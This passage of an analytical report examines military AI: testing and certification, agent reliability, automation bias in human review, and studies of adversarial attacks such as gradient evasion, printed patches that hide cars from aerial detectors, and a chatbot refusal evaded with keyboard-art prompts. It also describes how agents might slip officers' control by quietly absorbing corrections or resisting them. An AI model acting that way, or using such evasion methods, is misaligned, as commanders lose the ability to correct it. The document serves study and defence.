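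The study is therefore weak evidence about what a model would advise a real headquarters, where the instructions would be different and officers would read the advice. It is much better evidence that a model's restraint can depend on a detail a tester might not think to vary. Anyone certifying a model for planning should test it with the instructions, deadlines and staff roles it will have in use.

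### Does anyone need an explanation?

People have long used things they could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and researchers still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics work. Commanders can't trace the reasoning in a lieutenant's brain, so they rely on training, exams and a record of good judgment. If a model gets better results than the staff it assists, an army that refuses to use it until somebody can explain it may lose more people as a result.

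Testing can justify using something without a full explanation of how it works, and regulators have long approved medicines this way. Drug trials work because the patients in the trial resemble later patients and the pill stays the same. An opaque model is harder to certify through testing because developers replace language models every few months, and a wartime enemy will try to produce inputs unlike anything in the tests. A model's errors can also spread further than a person's. Lieutenants make different mistakes from one another, so one lieutenant's blind spot affects one unit, whereas thousands of users may share a single model and could all get the same wrong answer at the same time.

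It is more sensible to certify a model for a particular job than in general. At the headquarters that uses a model to draft supply plans, testers can collect a few hundred real plans from past exercises, fix the model version and the prompts, and compare the model's drafts with what the staff produced. Ordinary software can reject any plan that needs more fuel than the depot holds. An error rate of 1 per cent might be acceptable there, as long as officers catch most of the remaining errors. The same rate would be unacceptable for a model that can order a strike, and it would be hard to prove a much lower rate by testing alone. Certifying by job also makes a general-purpose model somewhat less appealing, because each new use requires a new approval.

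### Who tests models for the Pentagon?

The Pentagon tests models before it uses them. According to the California court record, the department and outside cloud companies ran security tests and their own evaluations of each new version of Claude before approving it. Evaluators gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic didn't run or supervise this testing, so it was more independent than a developer's own.

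Neither the results nor the number of trials is public. The methods described are black-box, so they would have the same limits as any sampling of behaviour. The government feared that the tests would miss hidden biases, but Judge Lin found nothing in the record to explain why they would.

The Pentagon also has an independent office for testing weapons, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so a programme office can't easily hide a bad result.

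Hegseth cut the office sharply on 27 May 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order cut the office from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader. A critical letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), instead counts authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. The letter adds that the office's oversight fell from 265 programmes to 173.

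The best independent account of the effects is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes than before, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented flaws.

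Hegseth may be right that the old office slowed some programmes down. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior officials said the cuts could speed up weapons fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight. According to the letter, however, the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts as of May 2026. GAO's findings show that the Pentagon had fewer independent testers to draw on just as it began to buy equipment that is unusually hard to test. But GAO studied weapons, not language models, so its findings don't show that anyone tested Claude or ChatGPT less carefully.

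Meanwhile, the pressure to adopt models quickly has grown. According to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence policy law (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers.

Congress has set a much slower timetable for assessing those models. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), which became law that December, requires the Pentagon to set up a team under its chief digital and AI officer by 1 June 2026. The team has until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, documentation, test procedures, security and ethical principles. The Pentagon must then assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. Developers will have replaced most of today's models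 by then, so the framework will be useful mainly if testers can repeat the assessment with little effort for each new version.

Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum standard of performance. The Pentagon will choose both the test and the pass mark, though it has to brief Congress within 30 days of completing each stage. A weak framework would therefore satisfy the statute, although the flexibility is reasonable because a threshold written into law in 2025 might already look outdated.

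A separate Pentagon directive sets a stricter process for autonomous weapons. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive those reviews for an urgent military need, but the law now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days. A language model that recommends targets to an officer might not count as an autonomous weapon, even if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation.

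The House Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 also proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Incident reports would greatly help testers, because failures in real use reveal conditions that their tests left out.

The current law also leaves out systems with few users. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and its failure or compromise could do serious harm. GenAI.mil and Maven both have far more users than that. But the Pentagon would have no duty under section 1533 to assess a planning tool built only for a cell of about 20 people, like the one in the Maven exercises, even though the tool could influence a whole campaign.

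## How reliable are agents over many steps, and can people catch their errors?

An agent that almost never makes a mistake on a single step can still fail often on long tasks, because each step is another chance to make one. To catch these mistakes, armed forces usually have a person review the agent's work before anyone acts on it. Review removes errors, but reviewers miss some, and they tend to miss more when the agent is usually right.

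### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent plans a supply convoy in 50 steps, such as reading a stock record or calling a route-planning program. Suppose also that each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that one mistake ruins the plan. The chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is then *p*ⁿ. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, the agent produces a sound plan about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). To reach 95 per cent overall, each step must be about 99.9 per cent reliable.

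| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Real agents do better than this when they can correct themselves. For instance, if the route-planning program returns an error message, the agent can try again. If it finds and repairs 80 per cent of its mistakes, its failure rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61 to 90 per cent.

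An agent is much worse at correcting a mistake when its check relies on the same misunderstanding. If it misreads a depot's location on step 3, it will use the wrong location in later steps, including the one where it checks the plan. If half of its mistakes are misunderstandings like this, which its own checks never find, it repairs only 40 per cent of all its mistakes, and its success rate over 50 steps is 74 per cent. A second copy of the same model may misread the same record in the same way. Ordinary software that compares the plan with the depot's database is a better check because it tends to fail for different reasons.

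Assuming that errors are independent can also make an agent look less reliable than it is. If its mistakes cluster in a few runs, more runs finish without error than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore a rough guide, so testers need to measure how a particular agent performs over whole tasks.

### Half the time is not good enough

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long skilled people take to do them. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is much shorter.

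In 2025 METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take people about an hour, and an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take them 15 minutes. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, later that year, were nearly five hours at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The task length had grown almost fivefold at 50 per cent success but had less than doubled at 80 per cent.

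That gap is wider than compounding alone would produce. If an agent failed at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 32 per cent of its 50 per cent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). That would give 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is close to METR's figure, but more than an hour and a half for Opus 4.5, which is longer than METR's figure. Opus 4.5 could finish some long tasks but still failed a fair number of short ones. METR's estimates have wide margins of error and come mostly from software tasks, so they offer only indirect evidence about military planning.

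Newer models have much longer horizons at both levels. However, even an agent that failed at a constant rate and had a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of only 3.2 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of less than nine minutes. The 50 per cent horizon is useful for tracking progress, but a commander who needs an agent to be right nearly every time can rely on it only for far shorter tasks.

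### Doing the same task twice

The most direct evidence on agents' reliability comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

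The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions to see whether the agent got the same result. They also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. From these tests they calculated twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety.

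An agent that succeeds on a task 80 per cent of the time has a 99.97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 33 per cent chance of succeeding all five times. A developer who shows only the best of five runs can make this agent look almost perfect. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

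Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and close to zero on the more open-ended research tasks. All the models produced inconsistent results, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. That would be a problem in a headquarters, where two officers will rarely phrase an order the same way.

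Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, and they broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. On the research tasks, however, the agents were not noticeably better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong.

The overall reliability score depends on debatable choices. Two-thirds of its consistency component measures whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money on each run. An auditor would care about that, but a commander might not mind if the agent reaches the right answer by a different route. The low consistency of results is harder to dismiss. The researchers also used only one software set-up per benchmark and had a language model judge rule-breaking. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus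 4.7, but not GPT-6 Astra.

### How a military agent might slip out of control

Rabanser and colleagues ran real agents, but on civilian tasks. Writers on military agents in 2026 have mostly reasoned from how the technology works. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) uses illustrative examples and lists six ways an officer could lose control of an agent while appearing to command it.

| Failure | Example |
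|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | An officer orders drones to "watch the bridge", and an agent leaves the approach roads uncovered |
| Correction absorption | The agent acknowledges a new order, but its revised plan does almost the same as the old one |
| Belief resistance | The agent has stored so much evidence for a false target that it gives the officer's correction little weight |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small, approved actions add up to something nobody can undo |
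| State divergence | After hours of operation, the officer's idea of what the agent is doing is out of date |
| Cascade severance | One faulty agent leads others to treat messages as suspect, until the whole group stops responding to orders |

To manage these failures, Sahoo proposes tests before deployment, monitoring during missions, and ways to restore control. Software would measure the six problems on scales from 0 to 1 and use the lowest result as a Control Quality Score. Above 0.8, the mission continues as normal. Between 0.4 and 0.6, agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they switch to a preset safe behaviour. These limits operate outside the agent, so it cannot plan around them.

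Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds in false sensor data, three drones accept it, and the score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells all the drones to ignore the false target, but one moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which limits the drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's assessments, and the mission returns to normal 22 minutes after the false data arrived.

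The score was the lowest of the measures, which at that point was the one for the gap between the drones' assessments and the commander's, at 0.58. The measure for corrections was 0.67, so the score would have been the same if every drone had obeyed the correction, as long as that gap remained. This contradicts Sahoo's claim that the score captured the combined effect of the false belief and the ignored correction. Taking the minimum is a cautious way to respond to one serious problem, but it does not show when several problems are getting worse together.

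Measuring the six problems would also be difficult. To test whether an agent understands its orders, Sahoo would have a panel write down in advance what each order means and compare this with what the agent does. Software probably could not do the same during a mission, when an officer may give an order the panel has not seen. Sahoo accepts that the measures need calibrating with real data, that monitoring them could overload officers, and that an enemy could lower the score to force agents that are working properly into a restricted mode.

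Limiting irreversible actions is more practical. Every action gets a score, from 0 for reading a database to 1 for transmitting permission to fire, and the agent must stop for approval when its total reaches a limit set by the commander. Ordinary software could enforce this. But the drones in the scenario each have a limit of 5, so each could take five fully irreversible actions before it had to stop. The scheme would therefore also need a rule that a person must approve any single grave action.

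### Why ordinary tests fit agents badly

Testing a language model on a sample of questions gives limited assurance, as the previous section explained, and agents add further problems. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions that underlie the usual tests but tend not to hold for agents.

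Three of them concern what testers can specify in advance. Testers normally group similar behaviours and try one from each group. But "reassign a unit" might mean moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, or moving the unit screening the main force an hour before an attack, which leaves the force exposed. Testers also prefer to choose a system's inputs, but an agent decides which sources to consult. If it reads different reports in bad weather, testers cannot easily tell whether the weather or the reports made its plan worse. Finally, testers assume they know which systems the agent connects to, but more may be added after approval, for example when another country joins a coalition network.

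Another three problems concern whether the agent stays the same. Since each step feeds into the next, two headquarters that give an agent the same problem may get quite different plans, so testers need to measure how much the plans vary as well as how good one plan is. An agent with a memory also changes during use, even if its weights stay fixed, and because the software version has not changed, no rule triggers a new test. When a new officer comes on watch, the agent may pass on its own earlier guesses alongside real observations without marking which are which. The agent's goals can also shift, and an agent that reorders its priorities because of new intelligence looks the same from outside as one that has misunderstood the commander.

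Testing parts separately is also less informative when several agents work together. One might produce a sound supply plan, another a sound strike plan and a third a sound surveillance plan, each based on a different timetable. Staff officers who once coordinated such plans would have had a chance to notice the clash. If an agent does the coordinating, the force may unintentionally lose that check.

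The eighth assumption is that a person can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues discuss why supervision gets harder but do not assess how to test this assumption, because testing it requires experiments on people.

They say they inferred most of these problems from the properties of agents and did no tests of their own. They relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already deal with some of the problems. Some of the research they cite is experimental, though, including a comparison of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A buyer could easily pay for a team of agents that performs no better than a single agent.

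They recommend making narrower claims and continuing to check them. A force could approve an agent for one role in stated conditions and have software block forbidden actions. It could also keep a frozen copy of the agent as originally tested, give it some of the same inputs as the working agent, and investigate when the two behave differently. Test results would expire after a set period. This all takes staff and money, and the Pentagon has cut its independent testing office.

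### Why people accept wrong advice

A human reviewer is supposed to catch whatever the tests miss. The main psychological obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is known as algorithm aversion.

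Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice in a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice attempts, they did ten trials with time limits of seven or ten seconds. In most trials, they then received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

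People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. That last group was small, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly. Participants were also more likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as well tested.

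*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier trials, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the survey respondents wrongly switched to the AI's answer in 9.0 per cent of cases and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These seem to be percentages of all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Since about half the advice was wrong, when it was wrong people probably followed it at least twice as often as these figures suggest.

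Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to take advice. In the practice round, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The cadets also did the experiment in 2025, three years after the public, by which time AI was much more familiar.

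The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser labelled "well-tested" as for one labelled as still in training. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in real life it would often be sensible. But in this experiment, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. The same habit could be dangerous with an official system that has passed its tests but is wrong in an unusual case.

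Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI help, they abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one 38 times, or about 7 per cent. The advice also led them to correct 29 mistakes. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

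The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. Officers would probably also correct fewer mistakes if a military interface let them approve with one click but made them write a justification to reject.

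People can become worse at catching a system's errors as the system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, because someone who has checked 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

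### What review can achieve in a day

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations a day, roughly the rate at which US forces struck targets at the start of the war with Iran. If 2 per cent are wrong and reviewers catch 70 per cent of those 20 errors, they stop 14 and miss six. The 70 per cent figure is only an illustration.

Review has cut the errors by more than two-thirds. That would be a very good result for supply requests, but it would be a disaster if the recommendations were for air strikes, because six a day would still be mistaken.

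The reviewers may struggle to keep up even this performance. If they also wrongly reject 5 per cent of the 980 sound recommendations, they will make 63 rejections a day, 49 of them mistaken. Reviewers who look back at their decisions will find that nearly four out of five rejections were unnecessary, and their commanders may press them to approve more. At five minutes per recommendation, the job also takes 83 hours a day, which would require more than ten people on eight-hour shifts. Two people working those shifts would have less than a minute for each recommendation.

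Making an agent more accurate may not reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose an update halves the error rate to 1 per cent, but reviewers come to trust the agent more and catch only 40 per cent of its mistakes. They now catch four of ten errors and miss six, as many as they missed before the update. The update saves the reviewers some work but does not make the results safer.

A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches 70 per cent of errors, adding the second cuts the number missed from six a day to 1.8. But suppose the agent left out the evidence that would have revealed four of those six errors. A second officer looking at the same screen will miss those four too, and the total will fall only to 4.6. Giving the second officer access to the original imagery and reports, and time to look at them, would be more useful.

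Reviewers could also focus on the cases where the agent is least confident. This works only if low confidence is a good sign of an error, and agents' confidence had improved little as a guide to errors on Rabanser and colleagues' open-ended tasks.

Armed forces can measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens and count how many staff find. A force could plant wrong recommendations in exercises, at a realistic rate, and count how many of them officers approve. It should not do this in live targeting, where a missed fake could kill somebody. Richard and colleagues also want forces to record how often officers reject recommendations and why. A very low rejection rate could mean the agent is excellent or that nobody is really checking, so forces need to read it alongside the results from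 planted errors.

### Target options within seconds

These questions became more pressing in June 2026, when the Pentagon launched Agent Network, one of the projects in Hegseth's January strategy. According to Richard and colleagues, its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". On 28 June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described what is very probably the same system.

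"Within seconds" describes how quickly the options arrive, not how long a commander has to consider them. A faster tool can leave more time for judgment, but a force may use the time it saves to strike more targets, leaving the commander no more time for each one than before.

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve every strike. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons normally need the senior reviews described in the previous section.

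A tool that only recommends targets might not count as an autonomous weapon, so the senior reviews could apply to a drone that picks its own target but not to an agent that picks 50 targets for officers to approve in a hurry. The directive has useful requirements for the weapons it covers, including realistic testing, training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The Pentagon could apply the same requirements to targeting agents, even if the directive does not oblige it to.

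### Can human judgment survive?

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that no amount of review would be enough for agents built on language models that combine battlefield data or manage a battle where people may be killed. She does not object to every military use of agents.

Davidovic starts from the broad agreement in international discussions of military AI that some human judgment must remain in decisions to use force. As a modest minimum, she proposes that somebody's judgment should be an important part of the explanation of why a particular target was hit. An agent that combines data decides which sensors to use, how to resolve conflicting reports, and when to consult a person. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and changes them as the situation develops, drawing on a memory that the commander may not have seen.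 Davidovic concludes that the agent has then made the decisions that best explain the choice of target, so the officer's approval no longer provides the human judgment that is supposed to remain in the decision.

She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police passed on evidence that he was near the scene but left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the mistake came from how the police selected the evidence. An officer who sees three reports linking a truck to enemy forces, but not a fourth showing children getting into it, can likewise reason well and still approve a terrible strike.

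Some governments object that the judgment of the people who design and test an agent before its use should count. Davidovic replies that an agent that keeps changing its goals and plans can end up too far from what those people intended. Others would have officers monitor the agent as it works. She thinks it does too much, too fast, for a person to follow, so the officers would need another AI to watch it and would then be supervising that AI rather than the choice of target.

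Her argument does not show that people would make better decisions. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending towards the ship. Relying more on the system could have saved those lives. An army that refuses a useful targeting agent will still make mistakes, so it has to compare the errors officers make with the agent to those they make without it.

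This reply is strong if human judgment is meant to protect civilians, because an agent that leads to fewer wrongful deaths serves that purpose. It is weaker if human judgment is meant to ensure that someone can be held responsible, or if people have a right not to be killed on a machine's judgment. Davidovic notes that supporters of human control have all these aims, which is partly why they disagree about what human control requires.

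A harder problem for Davidovic's view is that commanders have always relied on evidence that other people selected. A general who approves a strike has rarely seen the raw intelligence, yet few would say the general exercised no judgment. She could answer that human analysts made the earlier choices, so human judgment was present throughout and somebody can be asked to account for it. The disagreement is then about whether judgment has to come from the person who gives the order or can come from anyone in the chain. If it has to come from the commander, staff work was already a problem before AI. Otherwise, replacing analysts with agents removes human judgment that the commander's approval cannot restore.

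Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic because armed forces are already adopting these agents. She recommends instead that they stop treating human approval as their main safeguard, test agents more thoroughly, and keep some limits in ordinary code that no language model interprets. Her argument against relying on approval is strongest when an officer sees only the agent's summary and has a few seconds to decide. It is weakest when the officer can open the original sources, has several minutes to read them and regularly rejects recommendations, because the officer's judgment then clearly affects which targets are struck.

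## Which attacks on military AI are well studied?

Models make mistakes and reviewers miss some of them even without an attacker, and in a war the enemy will try to cause more. Researchers have studied some of these attacks for more than a decade, while others appeared only when language models began to use tools.

An attack is well studied, in the sense used here, if it passes four tests:

- Researchers agree on what the attack is.
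- Separate groups have repeated the experiments.
- Somebody has measured how well the defences work.
- The attack has worked outside the laboratory, on a system in real use.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the main reference for definitions, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025 edition). It treats models that predict or label things, such as those that find vehicles in Maven's imagery, separately from models that generate text or pictures. It classifies each attack by when it happens, what the attacker wants and can control, and how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker knows only its inputs and outputs.

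The main attacks in the taxonomy are data poisoning, evasion, model extraction, the recovery of training data and prompt injection, which is newer than the others. Data poisoning happens during training, while evasion makes a finished model give a wrong answer. Extraction copies the model, and data recovery reveals what its developer trained it on.

### How evasion works

An attacker looks for a small change to the input that makes the model as wrong as possible:

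maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the original input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and *δ* is the change the attacker makes to it. The model is *f*, and *y* is the correct answer. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, and *ε* is the largest size the attacker allows, often too small for a person to notice.

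Small changes can have a large effect because a model adds up so many of them. Suppose a very simple detector takes an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. A picture of a truck scores 1.5. An attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens the rest by 0.02. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, to −0.5, and the detector misses the truck.

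An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how a slight change to each pixel in an image would affect the model's error, shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeat. Researchers showed in 2013 that this reliably fools neural networks, and it has since worked on speech, video and malware detectors.

This is harder to do to a language model, because an attacker can't change a word by 2 per cent. Attackers try different wordings instead. In one example that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden term, but answered when the user drew the term as a picture made of keyboard characters.

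### Attacking a model without seeing inside it

An enemy will rarely have a military model's weights. But if it can send the model inputs, it can find a successful change to them by trial and error, typically in fewer than 1,000 attempts, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

An enemy without direct access to the target model can train a substitute on similar data, design an attack on the substitute and hope that it transfers to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between, for example, "truck" and "not a truck". Researchers got past Proofpoint's commercial email filter using a substitute model. But attacks don't always transfer. Patterns designed against the object detector YOLOv2 work poorly against its successor, YOLOv3, and against a rival design, Faster R-CNN. An army that keeps its choice of model secret therefore gets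 some protection, but not much if it uses a well-known design that the enemy can download.

### Printed patches seen from the air

An enemy can't edit the pictures a surveillance drone takes, so it has to change the scene. The usual method is a patch, a printed pattern that confuses the detector but may look strange to a person. The attacker limits how much of the picture the patch covers, but not how much it changes each pixel.

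*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first such trials with real cars. The detector, based on YOLOv3, gives each possible car a score from 0 to 1 for how confident it is that an object is there. The researchers pasted a random pattern onto photographs of a street and repeatedly adjusted its colours to lower the highest score in each picture. They also varied the pattern's size, angle and brightness so that it would not depend on one exact view, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

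They then printed two designs, a sheet about 1.2 m by 0.8 m for a car's roof and a set of three strips to lay on the ground around the car. They filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone.

The patches lowered the average score by 25 to 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the design. (Du and colleagues put the upper end at 85 per cent, but the largest average drop they list is 80.) With their detection threshold of 0.5, a car that first scored 0.9 would still be detected after the smallest drop, which would leave it at about 0.68, but not after the largest, which would leave it at 0.18. In digital tests on the street scene, the strips worked better than the roof sheet. Outdoors in sunlight they did worse, lowering the scores of two parked cars by 57 and 25 per cent, against 75 and 72 per cent for the sheet.

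*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported a much worse result for the attacker. The researchers, from the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University, placed patches on a Jeep's roof or on the ground and filmed the Jeep from a drone as it drove around a property in the California desert. One patch cut a detector's accuracy score from 0.71 to 0.02 when added to images digitally, but the printed patches did not work in a single frame.

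| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m |
| Images used to design the patch | The same street or car park, from the same height | Other places, from satellites, aircraft and a drone |
| Variation during design | Size, angle, brightness and contrast | Size only, and for one patch only |
| Effect outdoors | Average score fell by 25–80% | None |

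The differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Hartnett and colleagues found that resizing a patch to 89.5 per cent cancelled its effect, even in a digital test. They had designed one patch on satellite images with 30 cm pixels. At 160 pixels wide, it represented a sheet 48 m across, but they printed it 1.2 m across. A more careful attacker could avoid this mismatch, so the desert trial doesn't show that patches can't work from the air. But Du and colleagues knew the detector's weights, the place and the camera's height in advance, and an enemy would seldom know all three.

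Other physical evidence is more limited. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that patches worked on most of the aircraft its researchers photographed from various angles and distances, but these were scale models.

The most recent study is *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* by Woo and Lee (2026). In their digital tests, a roof patch cut a detector's accuracy from 56 to 6 per cent. They conclude that designing patches with simulated rain, fog and snow does not help. Those patches did lower the detector's confidence less than the others, but they lowered its accuracy more. The table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and contains the same eleven values, so it does not represent a second field trial. The detector is again YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. Many groups have reproduced evasion in digital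 tests, but few have tested it from the air, and the public trials provide little evidence about the detectors that armed forces use now.

### What the defences cost

For years, researchers published defences they had tested against weak attacks, and others then broke them. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs and another that defeated 13 defences. They think three approaches have held up, though each has a drawback.

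**Adversarial training** means attacking the model while it learns and showing it the altered inputs with the correct labels. It makes training slower and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose it lowers a detector's accuracy from 95 to 88 per cent on ordinary images and raises it from 10 to 55 per cent on attacked ones. The detector then makes fewer mistakes overall only if the enemy has tampered with more than about 13 per cent of the images. Few enemies could tamper with that many, but they would put their patches on the vehicles that matter most, so an army might reasonably accept more mistakes on ordinary images in return for missing fewer missile launchers.

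**Randomised smoothing** gives a mathematical guarantee, known as certified robustness. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the most common answer. In a standard version, no change smaller than *R* can alter that answer:

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the amount of noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that produce the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a distance on the bell curve. If *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 90 per cent, *R* is about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, so turning one pixel of a black-and-white image from black to white is a change of size 1. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes spread over the whole picture, but not a change that large to a single pixel or to a patch. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the model less accurate.

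**Formal verification** uses logic to prove that no change to the input within a set limit can alter a network's answer. It takes so much computation that it has worked mainly on fairly small networks.

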